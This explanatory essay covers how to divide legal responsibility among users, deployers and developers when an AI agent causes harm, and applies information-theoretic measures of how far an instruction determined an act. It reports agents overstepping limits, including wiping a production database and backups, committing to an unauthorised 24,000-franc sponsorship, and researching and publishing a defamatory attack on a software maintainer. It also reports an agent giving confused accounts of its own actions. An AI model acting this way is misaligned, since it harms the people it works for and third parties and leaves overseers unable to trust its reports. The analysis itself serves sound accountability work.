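# Dividing blame for an AI agent's act by how far the instruction determined it

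## What an instruction leaves open and who can be blamed

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out a series of steps to finish a task, using tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. The instruction it receives is usually only a sentence or two, so the agent makes many choices that the instruction did not cover. Occasionally one of those choices destroys data or spends money that nobody meant to spend. Someone, perhaps a judge or an insurer, then has to divide responsibility between the person who wrote the instruction, the firms that built the agent and the organisation that deployed it. Judging only by how far the instruction determined the harmful act can mislead, although it seems a natural place to start.

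### From one instruction to many steps

In *Acting with AI*, a proposal for handling agents under tort law (the law of civil wrongs), Yao (2026) describes step by step how an agent carries out an instruction. After the user gives the instruction, the agent breaks it into subgoals. It then repeatedly picks a tool, runs it, reads the result and sometimes revises the subgoals. In Yao's example, an agent asked to book the cheapest flight to a conference can search several airlines, compare prices and buy a ticket without further input from the user.

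A coding agent combines a language model with a harness, the program around the model. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model proposes a command and the harness runs it and returns the result, and the two repeat this until the turn is complete. The harness also holds the permissions and the confirmation prompts, and the company that wrote it may not be the company that trained the model.

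No instruction covers everything that happens in such a loop. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, argue that gaps are unavoidable because anticipating every scenario would take an impossible amount of effort. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds the same incompleteness in the instructions people give to human agents, and adds that when an agent asks for clarification, the person who delegated the task loses some of what delegation was meant to save. Since most instructions are loose somewhere, a loose instruction does not prove carelessness.

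An instruction can fix or leave open four things: the goal (the end state the user wants), the means (the operation that gets there), the target (the object operated on) and the limits (what the agent must leave alone or ask about first). Researchers who build tests for agents divide instructions in slightly different ways. Ji and colleagues vary the intended action, its object and how far the consequences reach, which they match to the information required to authorise a request under an access-control model from the US standards agency NIST. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses goal, context and constraints, and distinguishes ambiguous items from missing ones. In one of its tasks, the full instruction is to give a precise line count of a file. The ambiguous version is to give a suitable summary, and the version with the goal missing names the file but no deliverable.

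Limits need to be considered separately because an agent can finish the job without them. Over 20,160 runs with five models and four harnesses, Huang and colleagues found that unclear or missing constraints lowered the completion rate by only 2.1 percentage points but lowered compliance with those constraints by 73 points. The drop in compliance reflects less badly on the agents than it seems to, since the scoring held them to rules that nobody had told them. It is still the more relevant figure for dividing blame, because a user who forgets to state a limit will often get a finished task and no warning that anything went wrong.

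### The backup example

In an invented case, a user at a small firm notices that a disk is nearly full and tells an agent to "free up space on the server". The agent lists the largest folders, finds one full of backup archives that nobody has opened for months, and deletes it. The folder held the firm's only backups, including older customer records that existed nowhere else. The deletion is the harmful step, meaning the action in the agent's sequence that did the damage.

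Now keep the deletion the same and change what the user typed.

| Wording | Goal | Means | Target | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "free up space on the server" | fixed, with no amount | open | open | open |
| "delete the old backup" | unstated | fixed | fixed if only one backup exists, ambiguous if there are several | open |
| "free up space but never touch backups" | fixed, with no amount | open | open, apart from backups | one limit fixed |
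| "clear the folder archive-2025" | unstated | fixed | fixed | nothing outside the folder |

In the last row the backup happens to sit inside the named folder.

Real cases come close to this. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reported that Sebastien Guillemot had asked Anthropic's model Claude for a script to clear up temporary files left by other agents. He lost 700 GB of data, including a week's work, during a safety test of that script.

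### The parties

The user is whoever gives the agent its task. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. In the example, the deployer is the firm, which gave the agent a login that could delete anything on the server. The developer is whoever built the agent, often two companies, one for the model and one for the harness. The user and deployer can be the same person, as when a freelancer runs an agent on a laptop. An agent works under several sets of instructions at once. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes them as nested, with the developer's standing instructions running in the background and the user's prompt setting the goals, tasks and limits inside them.

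After a real loss, the people involved seldom agree on whom to blame. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which maksoftware for rental businesses, together with all the backups. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. The founder blamed the harness (Cursor), the model inside it (Claude Opus 4.6) and the cloud provider Railway, whose interface wiped the backups along with the database, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Ji and colleagues also point to the instruction, because the user reportedly meant the agent to work only in staging, a test copy of the live system, but nothing in the instruction enforced that. In another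 case, sources told a newspaper that an agent with access to a production server had deleted a finished season of a television show, but in October the Swedish broadcaster TV4 attributed the loss to "the human factor" after its own investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

The remaining candidate for blame is the system itself, which issued the delete command. It can be judged a cause of the loss, as a burst pipe is the cause of a flood. But it cannot compensate anyone, because it owns nothing and no court can order it to pay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which deals partly with Indian law, concludes that an agent "can owe nothing", so the duty has to move to someone else, and predicts that courts will treat the system as the deployer's instrument. Nor can the system be punished.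 A developer can retrain or withdraw a model after an accident, but that is a repair, and the developer bears its cost.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement by lawyers and other experts on harm that nobody set out to cause, starts from the same premise. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) draws out a consequence for vicarious liability, the rule under which an employer answers for an employee's wrong. The employee must be liable first, and an AI system cannot be, so the employer cannot be vicariously liable for what the system does. Gabison and Xian, who write about US law, assume for their analysis that vicarious liability does reach the person who delegates. On the English view, a claimant must instead point to something that a human or a company did wrong, or to a duty that the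 defendant cannot hand to anyone else, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. A hospital can breach that duty even if it chose its AI carefully, so liability, a legal duty to answer for harm, can exist without moral blame.

Who bears the duty is in dispute. The taskforce, quoted in the law firm Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, thinks it highly likely that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable for harm from a system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) leans towards the user, who on its account has final responsibility for choosing to use the whole chain of services. In California, a 2025 statute, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from offering the system's autonomy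 as a standalone defence. As Yao notes, the statute does not settle how to divide the loss among the remaining defendants.

### Four questions that people run together

"The user told it to" can mean at least four things, each of which has to be judged separately. It can mean that the instruction determined the act, leaving the agent little choice. It can mean that the instruction permitted the act, which puts the deletion within the authorised scope, the actions that the wording allows expressly or by implication. It can mean that the harm would not have happened without the instruction. Or it can mean that the user was at fault for taking less care than a sensible person would have.

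The instruction "Free up space on the server" determined very little of what the agent did. The agent could have emptied caches or compressed old logs, and either might have freed enough space. Whether the wording permitted deleting the backup is arguable, because backups do take up space, but hardly any firm would want to lose its only one. The instruction was clearly a but-for cause of the harm, since the agent would not have deleted the backup without it. Fault could lie with the user for setting no limit, with the firm for giving an agent delete rights over its only backup, with the developer for letting an irreversible command run without confirmation, or with all of them to some degree.

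If the instruction had included "but never touch backups", the answer to the first two questions would be no, because it would have ruled the deletion out. It would still be a but-for cause, since an idle agent deletes nothing, so causation alone is not enough to blame the user. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells a similar case. A researcher at Meta told an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. The agent's memory system dropped that condition, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Because the agent was no longer working from the instruction she wrote, the question of fault shifts towards whoever built the memory system.

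By contrast, "Clear the folder archive-2025" determined the deletion almost completely and explicitly permitted it. But if a colleague had moved the backup into that folder overnight without telling anyone, the user ordered the exact act that did the harm without being careless. If a scheduled job was going to empty the folder at midnight anyway, the instruction still determined and permitted the act, but the records would have been lost even without the instruction. "Delete the old backup" is less clear. The user plainly authorised a deletion, perhaps in the mistaken belief that a newer copy existed, and someone might fairly ask the developer why the agent never checked for one.

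An act can also serve the user's goal but exceed what the user permitted. Yao cites a *New York Times* case in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Sponsorship makes sense as a way to get into Davos, but Heyneman had not authorised it. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

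### Why looseness cannot set the share by itself

If a user's share of the blame fell as the instruction got looser, users could reduce their blame by choosing to give looser instructions. Someone who wanted a risky thing done would have a reason to ask for the result without specifying the method, then feign surprise at what the agent did.

People do behave somewhat like this when the setting makes it easy. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. This fell to about 75% when participants had to delegate the reporting to a machine and specify which number it should report for each roll. It was about 50% when they only had to choose a sample of past reports to train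 the machine on, and about 15% when they turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". More people asked for cheating when they had to say less about how the machine would do it. In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate, and the figures were nearly the same among those who did.

These results apply less directly to users who type their instructions. When 390 other participants wrote to the agent in their own words, about a quarter asked for some cheating by their own account (outside raters put it at 40%), which is close to the share who cheated using explicit rules and far below the share who did so using the dial. Having to write out the request seems to restore some restraint. The dial was also a strict measure, since it counted any setting short of full accuracy as dishonest. And the participants had a reason to cheat, whereas a user who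 asks for a disk to be cleared usually wants only that. Still, the experiments establish that vagueness can be a way of asking for something, and a rule that always rewards vagueness would also reward people who use it that way.

The opposite rule, under which a loose instruction never reduces the user's blame, fails for a different reason. The user who wrote "free up space" would answer for the deletion exactly as if the message had named the backup. Yao argues that users often cannot predict which path an agent will take, and that developers cannot predict it either. Gabison and Xian add that users may be poorly placed to spot a defect in an agent and unable to fix one if they do, though they also accept the providers' complaint that nobody can price a risk when the customer decides where the agent runs. Huang suggests that if nobody can specify the outcome in advance, the instruction grants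 a licence rather than defining a task. That describes open-ended requests well, but it doesn't settle who should pay when the licence holder, the agent, has no money and cannot be sued.

Both rules fail because they treat an instruction's looseness as a single quantity that always affects blame in the same way. A gap should count against the user if they left it on purpose, but not if no reasonable person would have thought to close it. If a confirmation prompt would have closed that second kind of gap in seconds, the people who decided against the prompt should have to justify their decision.

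Telling these apart takes several stages, each building on the last. The investigator first uses the interaction log, the timed record of instructions, tool calls, approvals and results, to reconstruct the order of events and identify the harmful step. Yao supplies a sorting rule for this. The investigator then assesses how much of that step the instruction determined, which requires evidence on what agents do as instructions grow vaguer. Next, the investigator asks whether the instruction authorised the step and who controlled the means. To decide control, lawyers have long used a test based on who had the right to direct how the work was done. The investigator then examines causation, followed by what each person knew and intended. Experiments on how ordinary people divide blame provide a check on the result before anyone sets the shares.

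## Reconstructing the order and finding the harmful step

The investigator starts by collecting everything that instructed the agent, with dates: the user's first message and later additions, the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer or deployer), configuration files, scheduled tasks and notes saved from earlier sessions. The investigator also records the agent's permissions, since a login that can delete anything determines what the agent is able to delete, which the user may never have considered. Approvals are included too, even those the user gave in advance. Yao treats a user's switch to autonomous mode as a separate event in the log, in which the user knowingly relaxed control.

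The investigator then breaks the run into decisions and notes who made each one. In the backup example, the user decided that the disk needed space. The firm decided that the agent could reach the backup folder when it created the login. The agent decided to look at the largest folders, to treat unopened archives as waste and to delete them instead of compressing them. Whoever configured the confirmation prompts decided that the delete command would run without one. The agent's reasoning went wrong when it classed the archives as waste, but the firm lost nothing until the command ran, so the deletion is the harmful step. The earlier decisions still matter because whoever made each one could have prevented the deletion.

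*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* divides a run more finely, at every hand-off between the user, the harness, the model and the tools. Each part is responsible for what it accepts. If the model proposes a destructive command, the harness is responsible for running it, because it could have blocked the command, and the tool's access settings are responsible for letting it through. This is a good way to find every point at which something could have stopped the deletion, but it is less useful for dividing the blame, since any responsibility assigned to a harness has to pass to the owner.

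### Yao's three types of interaction

Yao's framework classifies the harmful step by how it relates to what the human planned. It relies on the log, which contains a sequence of goals and actions that a court can read. Yao rejects two more obvious approaches, establishing the user's intent and examining the model's inner workings. Investigators can rarely prove what a user intended by a loose instruction, and research on the inner workings of neural networks is too immature to serve as evidence of what a model "decided".

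The idea of a plan comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treats a plan as a commitment that rules out some options and guides the smaller plans that fill it in. Someone who plans to catch a train at eight cannot rationally also plan to be at a concert across town at that time. People use plans to govern their own conduct over time. Plans stay fairly stable while people act on them, though new information can change them.

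Bratman also set out what it takes for two people to act together and not just side by side. Each must intend that they act jointly. Their smaller plans must interlock, so that each intends to reach the goal through the other's part. Each must respond to what the other does and keep going as long as the other does, and both must know all this about each other. Yao does not believe that AI systems meet these conditions. But agents adjust to feedback and break a goal into steps, which imitates the conditions well enough that users supervise them less. Yao therefore uses the conditions to diagnose what went wrong. If the agent's smaller plan never became part of the user's, the legal issue is control and authority. If the user lacked information that the system should have shown, the issue is misleading information or a missing warning. If the agent stopped responding to the user's goals, the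 issue is poor monitoring or, in extreme cases, an agent that abandoned the task.

From this Yao derives three types of interaction:

- **Pure tool use.** The human controls each step, as with a calculator or a search engine. Ordinary law on defective products and inadequate warnings applies.
- **Collaborative planning.** The human and the system each settle part of the plan. Usually the human sets the goal and the agent works out the means, as in the Davos case. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor. It can also run the other way, with the system proposing something that a human carries out. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Liability then depends on whether the system disclosed its uncertainty and whether the professional checked.
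- **Autonomous drift.** The agent changes its own subgoals or starts actions without checking with the user, and leaves any plan the user could be taken to have endorsed. Yao's example, drawn from lawsuits against Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that moves by degrees towards encouraging self-harm, which the user never asked for. Here Yao borrows the rule on employees who go off on a frolic of their own, and places liability on the developer.

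The boundary between collaborative planning and drift matters most for a loose instruction, because on Yao's account a user answers for much less once the agent has drifted. Yao's sorting rule draws it with four questions that a court can check against the log:

1. Does the log contain a goal that a human set?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
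3. Did the step fall within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? A step is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or reaches outside the user's ordinary environment.

If the chain holds, the step counts as collaborative planning even if it was unauthorised and harmful. It counts as drift if there is no such chain, or if the agent pursued a new final aim that it never raised with the human. The agent has a duty to ask for confirmation before a high-risk step, but the risk does not change whether the step counts as planning or drift.

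The deletion of the backup is easy to classify as collaborative planning with a missing confirmation. The user set a goal, the agent listed the largest folders and deleted one to meet it, the login allowed the deletion, and nobody confirmed this irreversible act. If the user had added "but never touch backups", the type would be the same, because deleting the backup would still have been a means of freeing space. The prohibition could change only the third answer, and only if "permissions" covers limits in the instruction as well as the login's technical rights, which Yao leaves open. So the rule can locate a step even when it is unclear whether the user allowed it.

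Yao applies the questions to the step that did the harm because one run can pass through several types. If a court gave the whole incident one label, it could excuse a bad ending because the start was harmless, or treat the original request as reckless because of how the run ended.

### The attack on a software maintainer

The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is the first of four posts by Scott Shambaugh about what an agent did to him in February 2026. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python plotting library. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change, and Shambaugh closed the pull request because Matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand any new code. The agent then went through his past contributions, searched the web for personal information about him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice,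 insecurity and fear of competition. The post presented some invented details as fact. The agent also replied to the closed pull request with a link to the post, as Willison (2026) noted at the time.

The person who ran the agent, its user and deployer in one, came forward anonymously after six days. Shambaugh's fourth post, which the AI Incident Database reprints, quotes the operator's statement at length. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own machines, and the operator switched it between models from several providers. Taking the statement at face value, the decisions fall out like this:

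| Stage | What the operator set | What the agent chose | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | The goal (find and fix bugs in scientific software), the accounts, scheduled tasks, an instruction to blog often | Perhaps some lines of its own personality file | Unclear |
| Code change | A standing instruction to find projects and submit fixes | The project and the fix | Shambaugh, who closed the request |
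| Writing the post | Habitual replies such as "respond how you want" | To research Shambaugh and attack his character | Nobody |
| Publication | A blog that the agent could post to unaided | To publish, and to link to the post from the closed request | Nobody |
| Afterwards | "you should act more professional", and six more days of running | To post an apology and leave the attack online | The operator, to some extent |

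The damage began with publication, since a draft on a private machine harms nobody's reputation. Leaving the post online was a further step with a different cause. By then the agent had told the operator about the negative feedback, so not having read the post excuses less of what followed.

Yao uses this case to show why a single label fails. Yao classes the original delegation as collaborative planning. The interaction moved towards drift when the agent turned criticism into a personal attack. Publication then raised a design question, because nothing required the agent to ask before it took a step with legal consequences.

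The middle classification is doubtful under Yao's own rule. The operator wanted the agent to submit fixes, document its dealings on GitHub (the site that hosts the code) and keep its blog active. Shambaugh read the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. If he was right, the attack was a vicious means to a goal the operator had set, which makes it collaborative planning. Yao says of the Davos sponsorship that a step is not a substituted goal merely because it was unauthorised or harmful, and the same reasoning should apply here. The case for drift is stronger if the agent had given up on getting the code accepted and only wanted to retaliate. Public evidence cannot settle this, because nobody outside has seen the subgoals the agent recorded between the rejection and the post.

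The lines in the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, are even harder to attribute. They included "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", but also the limit "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh's second post explains that both the operator and the agent could edit the file, and that OpenClaw's default version invites the agent to do so. Any given line could therefore have come from OpenClaw's developers, the operator or the agent. The operator did not know when the two combative lines had been added or changed. Comparing the file with the default shows which lines differ, but an investigator would need a dated history of every edit to find out who changed them.

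Shambaugh gave a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. His third post, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, shows the account active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. That is good evidence that software was producing the activity, but it does not rule out one message from the operator in the eighth hour. In his fourth post, Shambaugh acknowledged that the operator could have sent messages throughout and that he had no logs beyond GitHub. He also argued that the exact scenario does not matter, since easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. That is fair as a public warning, but the scenario matters a great deal for dividing blame, because an operator who ordered the attack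 would be the author of the harmful step.

### Gaps in the record

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) distinguishes an agent's reliability from its traceability, meaning whether someone can reconstruct the chain from the user's request to the final action. The Rathbun case shows how traceability can fail. According to Shambaugh, no single provider had the full picture because the operator switched between models. Only the operator's machine could have held a complete record, and the operator was anonymous. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified.

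Records can also be split between parties when everyone involved is known. In August 2026 a US appeals court concluded, on a preliminary record, that users of Perplexity's shopping agent, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's site. HaystackID, a firm that sells evidence-collection services, wrote in an analysis of the ruling that the person who has to answer for the agent may hold only a small part of the record, with the rest on the provider's servers. A US litigant must produce documents in their "possession, custody, or control", but courts disagree about whether control requires a legal right to demand the records or only the practical ability to get them. A chat history that a user can export probably qualifies, but the provider's internal activity data may not.

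If the provider is not a party to the case, the claimant can subpoena it, but a federal privacy statute generally bars covered providers from giving civil litigants the content of communications without consent. Meanwhile, the provider keeps deleting records on its usual schedule, and a letter asking it to preserve them does not bind it. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, but OpenAI was the defendant in that case. On the first day, an investigator should therefore export whatever records the user can access, and should ask for a preservation order early.

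Some actions never enter a protected record. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports a scan of OpenClaw that found an add-on instructing the agent to change its own memory file, which influences later sessions. Nothing would reveal the change. Another add-on could download and run code from an unverified source, making the resulting actions impossible to trace back. The scan's software classed about 90% of its 680 raw findings as likely false alarms, so the scan is better evidence of how records can fail than of how often they do.

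An agent's own account of its actions is less reliable than a log. In a comment after the attack, MJ Rathbun wrote that its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments, but also that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh called the comment confused and advised against putting much weight on it, yet he later counted the agent's statements about when it received guidance as evidence that it had acted alone. A language model asked for its reasons produces a plausible explanation from the text in its context, and that explanation may not match what caused the act. The same caution applies to Yao's second question, which allows stated subgoals to count as links in the chain. If an agent wrote "support open science" before publishing the attack, the attack would count as linked to the operator's goal, whether or not that was the agent's reason. Tool calls are stronger evidence because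 they record what the agent did.

Human accounts can also be unreliable. The operator's published statement says "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but "did" is almost certainly a slip for "did not", since the surrounding sentences deny any part in the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports the statement as a denial. The operator also had good reason to play down their involvement. Both problems would matter much less if the original messages were available.

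Hindsight affects how people read even a complete log. After the attack, Shambaugh found it easy to see how an agent with those lines in its file would write it. He also found the file remarkable mainly for how ordinary it was, since it used none of the tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards. Someone reading it on 10 February would probably have expected blunt replies to code reviews, and perhaps a rude blog post, but not research into a stranger's life. A partial remedy is to write the timeline forwards and note beside each decision only what the person making it could see at the time. This spares the operator some blame for the file's wording, but none for the six days after publication.

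### Who should suffer when the log is missing

Yao argues that whoever controls the logging, whether developer or deployer, should keep tamper-evident records before any accident happens, so that any later alteration shows. These should cover prompts, tool calls, approvals, permissions, the state of the system and each time the agent checked its course with the user. Yao also asks for standard formats and a documented chain of custody. Tamper-evidence protects only what the system recorded, though, so if a log omits changes to the memory file, it can be intact and still not help settle a dispute about those changes.

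Yao acknowledges that the framework has a conflict of interest, because the company most likely to face liability often holds the main evidence. If its log is missing or selective, Yao would let the court draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the lost records would have hurt the party that should have kept them. The court could also shift the burden of proof, so that a harness company with no record of a confirmation prompt would have to prove that the user saw one. It could penalise the destruction of evidence and treat poor logging as a sign that the product was defective.

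An adverse inference decides who bears the uncertainty, but it doesn't establish what happened. *No One to Blame* (2026) applies 20 diagnostic questions about accountability to OpenClaw, using public sources that include Shambaugh's report. Where it finds no trace of a problem, it records "not detected" rather than "absent", because a problem might exist without appearing in those sources. An investigator should likewise mark a gap in the log as unknown and leave the court to decide whether to draw an adverse inference from it.

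Whether a court holds missing records against a party should depend on who could have kept them. A user whose provider deleted the logs on schedule has hidden nothing. It is harder to judge a business customer that negotiated a contract under which the provider keeps no data, since it may have wanted privacy but also known it was giving up evidence. In the Rathbun case, a court would draw the inference mainly against the operator, who controlled the machine, but it can do so only if it can identify the operator.

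Yao presents the framework as a proposal for how courts should allocate liability, and says that nobody has tested it against court decisions or how people ordinarily rely on agents. It rests mainly on US tort law. Yao suggests applying it to existing lawsuits and running controlled surveys, partly because users may learn to click through confirmation prompts without reading them. Yao also concedes that strict liability, which doesn't require the claimant to prove fault, would serve victims better where evidence of the interaction is genuinely unavailable.

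## Measuring how much of the action the instruction accounts for

After finding the harmful step, the investigator judges how far the instruction determined it. For "delete the old backup", reading the instruction is probably enough. For looser wording, the investigator can use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, to calculate a number that compares how likely the act was given the instruction with how likely it would have been otherwise. The calculation is short, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what "otherwise" means.

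### Surprisal, entropy and mutual information

The surprisal of an event measures how unexpected it was. An event with probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits. A coin landing heads has probability 1/2 and a surprisal of 1 bit. Six heads in a row has probability 1/64 and a surprisal of 6 bits. An event that is certain to happen has a surprisal of 0 bits.

Entropy is the average surprisal of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an agent has four ways to free disk space and picks each equally often, its choice has an entropy of 2 bits. If it picks one 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. If it always picks the same one, the entropy is zero.

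Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one thing after someone learns another. Mutual information is the amount by which the uncertainty fell. If learning what the user typed cuts the uncertainty about the agent's action from 2 bits to half a bit, the instruction and the action share 1.5 bits. Mutual information is an average and cannot be negative, but the same subtraction for one instruction and one act can give a negative number, because an instruction can make a particular act less likely.

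### A measure built for authorship

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, wanted to know how much of an AI-assisted text came from the person who prompted it. They write x for the person's input and y for the text, and compare the text's surprisal without the input, I(y), with its surprisal given the input, I(y|x):

phi = (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y)

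Phi is the surprisal that the input removed, divided by the total surprisal. A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment as it writes, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate both amounts.

To test phi, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 items each from paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They had models write new versions from progressively less input: the full text to polish, a summary, a title and, except for poems, a subject of a few words. Phi generally fell as the input shrank. Three annotators then compared 1,500 pairs of outputs, shown with their inputs, and chose the output in each pair with more human contribution. The majority choice matched phi in 95.93% of pairs.

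That figure slightly overstates how well phi matches people's judgments. The researchers chose only pairs whose phi values differed by more than 0.1, and most disagreements came where the gap was under 0.2, so the annotators never saw the hardest comparisons. They were also shown a definition of human contribution as the information in the input relative to the total information in the output, so they were applying something close to phi in words. The result supports phi as a measure of that idea, but doesn't show whether people would arrive at the idea unprompted.

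Xie and colleagues built phi for questions about the authorship of text. They list computer code among the outputs it does not yet cover, and they say it is not a normative judgment about creative value or authorship. They neither proposed nor tested applying it to an agent's actions. In that application, y is the harmful step and x is the user's instruction, while the system prompt, the permissions and the server's contents stay the same in both terms.

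### The backup in bits

Suppose an agent is told to do routine maintenance, with no mention of disk space, and deletes the backup folder in one run out of 64. This rate is the baseline. It and the other probabilities below are invented.

| Instruction | Chance of deleting the backup | Surprisal | phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine maintenance (baseline) | 1/64 | 6 bits | n/a |
| "free up space on the server" | 1/4 | 2 bits | (6 − 2)/6 = 0.67 |
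| "delete the old backup" | 1 | 0 bits | (6 − 0)/6 = 1 |
| "free up space but never touch backups" | 1/256 | 8 bits | (6 − 8)/6 = −0.33 |

The negative value means the instruction made the deletion less likely, and the agent deleted the backup anyway. The 0.67 is easier to misread. It means that "free up space" accounts for two-thirds of the act as phi measures it, even though an agent given that instruction spares the backup three times out of four. Phi is calculated from bits, and each doubling of the act's probability removes one bit. Going from 1/64 to 1/4 multiplies the probability by 16 and removes 4 bits, while going from 1/4 to certainty multiplies it by only 4 and removes 2.

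A plain difference in probability gives quite different scores. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a measure for agents, defining a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm with that party's decisions minus the probability without them. If we use the baseline as the probability without the instruction, the three instructions score 0.23, 0.98 and −0.01. A user's lawyer would prefer 0.23 to 0.67, and there is no mathematical reason to reject that choice. Hu and colleagues count a contribution towards responsibility only if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. They also concede that the contribution is "a theoretical anchor rather than a directly observed quantity". In their experiments, they trained monitors to predict from the early part of a run whether it would fail. That could help someone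 stop a bad run, but it doesn't estimate what would have happened without a given party's decisions.

Suppose a second agent clears out unopened archives in half of all maintenance runs. The baseline is 1/2 and "free up space" leaves it at 1/2, so both surprisals are 1 bit and phi is 0. The user typed the same words and lost the same backup, but the act came from the agent's defaults, which the developer and perhaps the deployer can change. Agents do have such defaults. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) reports that agents working through websites tended towards frugality and conformity when given no value or preference to follow.

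If the user tells this second agent to "delete the old backup", phi is 1, as it was for the first agent. But the instruction removed 6 bits of surprisal in the first case and only 1 in the second, where the agent already had a 50% chance of deleting the backup. Phi doesn't show this difference, so an expert who reports phi should also report the two surprisals used to calculate it. If the agent was certain to delete the backup whatever the user typed, phi is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

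### The human's unique share

An older measure comes from research on people who work alongside automated systems. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human's share as the part of the outcome that the automation leaves unexplained:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken, and H(Z) is its entropy. Y stands for what the automation observed, how it analysed that and what it chose. The human's share is 0 if Y completely determines Z and 1 if Z is independent of Y.

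Suppose an alarm sounds half the time, and the operator does what it indicates nine times out of ten, whether it sounds or stays silent. The operator's action has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing what the alarm did reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the operator's share is 47%. The share is this large even though the operator nearly always complies, because one departure in ten leaves a good deal of uncertainty about the action.

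The model assumes that the underlying probabilities stay constant (stationarity) and that watching the system for long enough would reveal them (ergodicity). Douer and Meyer's main example pairs a weapon system that classifies objects with a human who decides whether to engage them. Here they also assume that the human is rational, knows how good the automation is, has independent information and has the same priorities as the automation. Under those assumptions, the human's share drops below 20% once the automation is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, even though the human makes the final decision on every engagement.

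Douer and Meyer (2019) then checked this against behaviour in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. They asked 60 students to act as quality inspectors, sorting rectangles into intact and defective items by height, with a coloured light suggesting a classification. The researchers varied how hard the rectangles were to tell apart and how accurate the light was. Afterwards the students rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

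| Student's accuracy | Light's accuracy | Share predicted | Share measured | Student's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The ratings fall in the same order as the predictions, so people's sense of responsibility roughly follows the model. The large gap is in the second row, where students overrated their own eyesight and overruled a light that was more accurate than they were. They would have scored higher by obeying it, so part of their 46% reflects bad judgment. The ratings also depended more on how good the students thought the light was than on how much they had contributed, which is a reason for caution when a user says after an accident that the agent did it all.

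ResQu can't be applied to agents without modification. It counts the automation's choice of action as part of Y, and when an agent runs the delete command itself, that choice determines the outcome. The user's share is therefore 0 for both "delete the old backup" and "free up space". The formula has to treat the instruction as known instead, and attribute the remaining uncertainty to everything else. The fraction of the uncertainty about the action that the instruction removes is then the mutual information between instruction and action, divided by the entropy of the action. This is Theil's uncertainty coefficient, which Douer and Meyer discuss as a relative of their own measure. It is in effect phi averaged over many instructions and acts.

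### Running the agent again

An investigator who cannot see a model's probabilities can estimate them by restoring the server and the agent to their state before the run in a sealed copy, giving the same instruction many times, and counting how often each action occurs. The entropy of those counts is the action entropy. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) describes software that calculates several entropies from ordinary logs.

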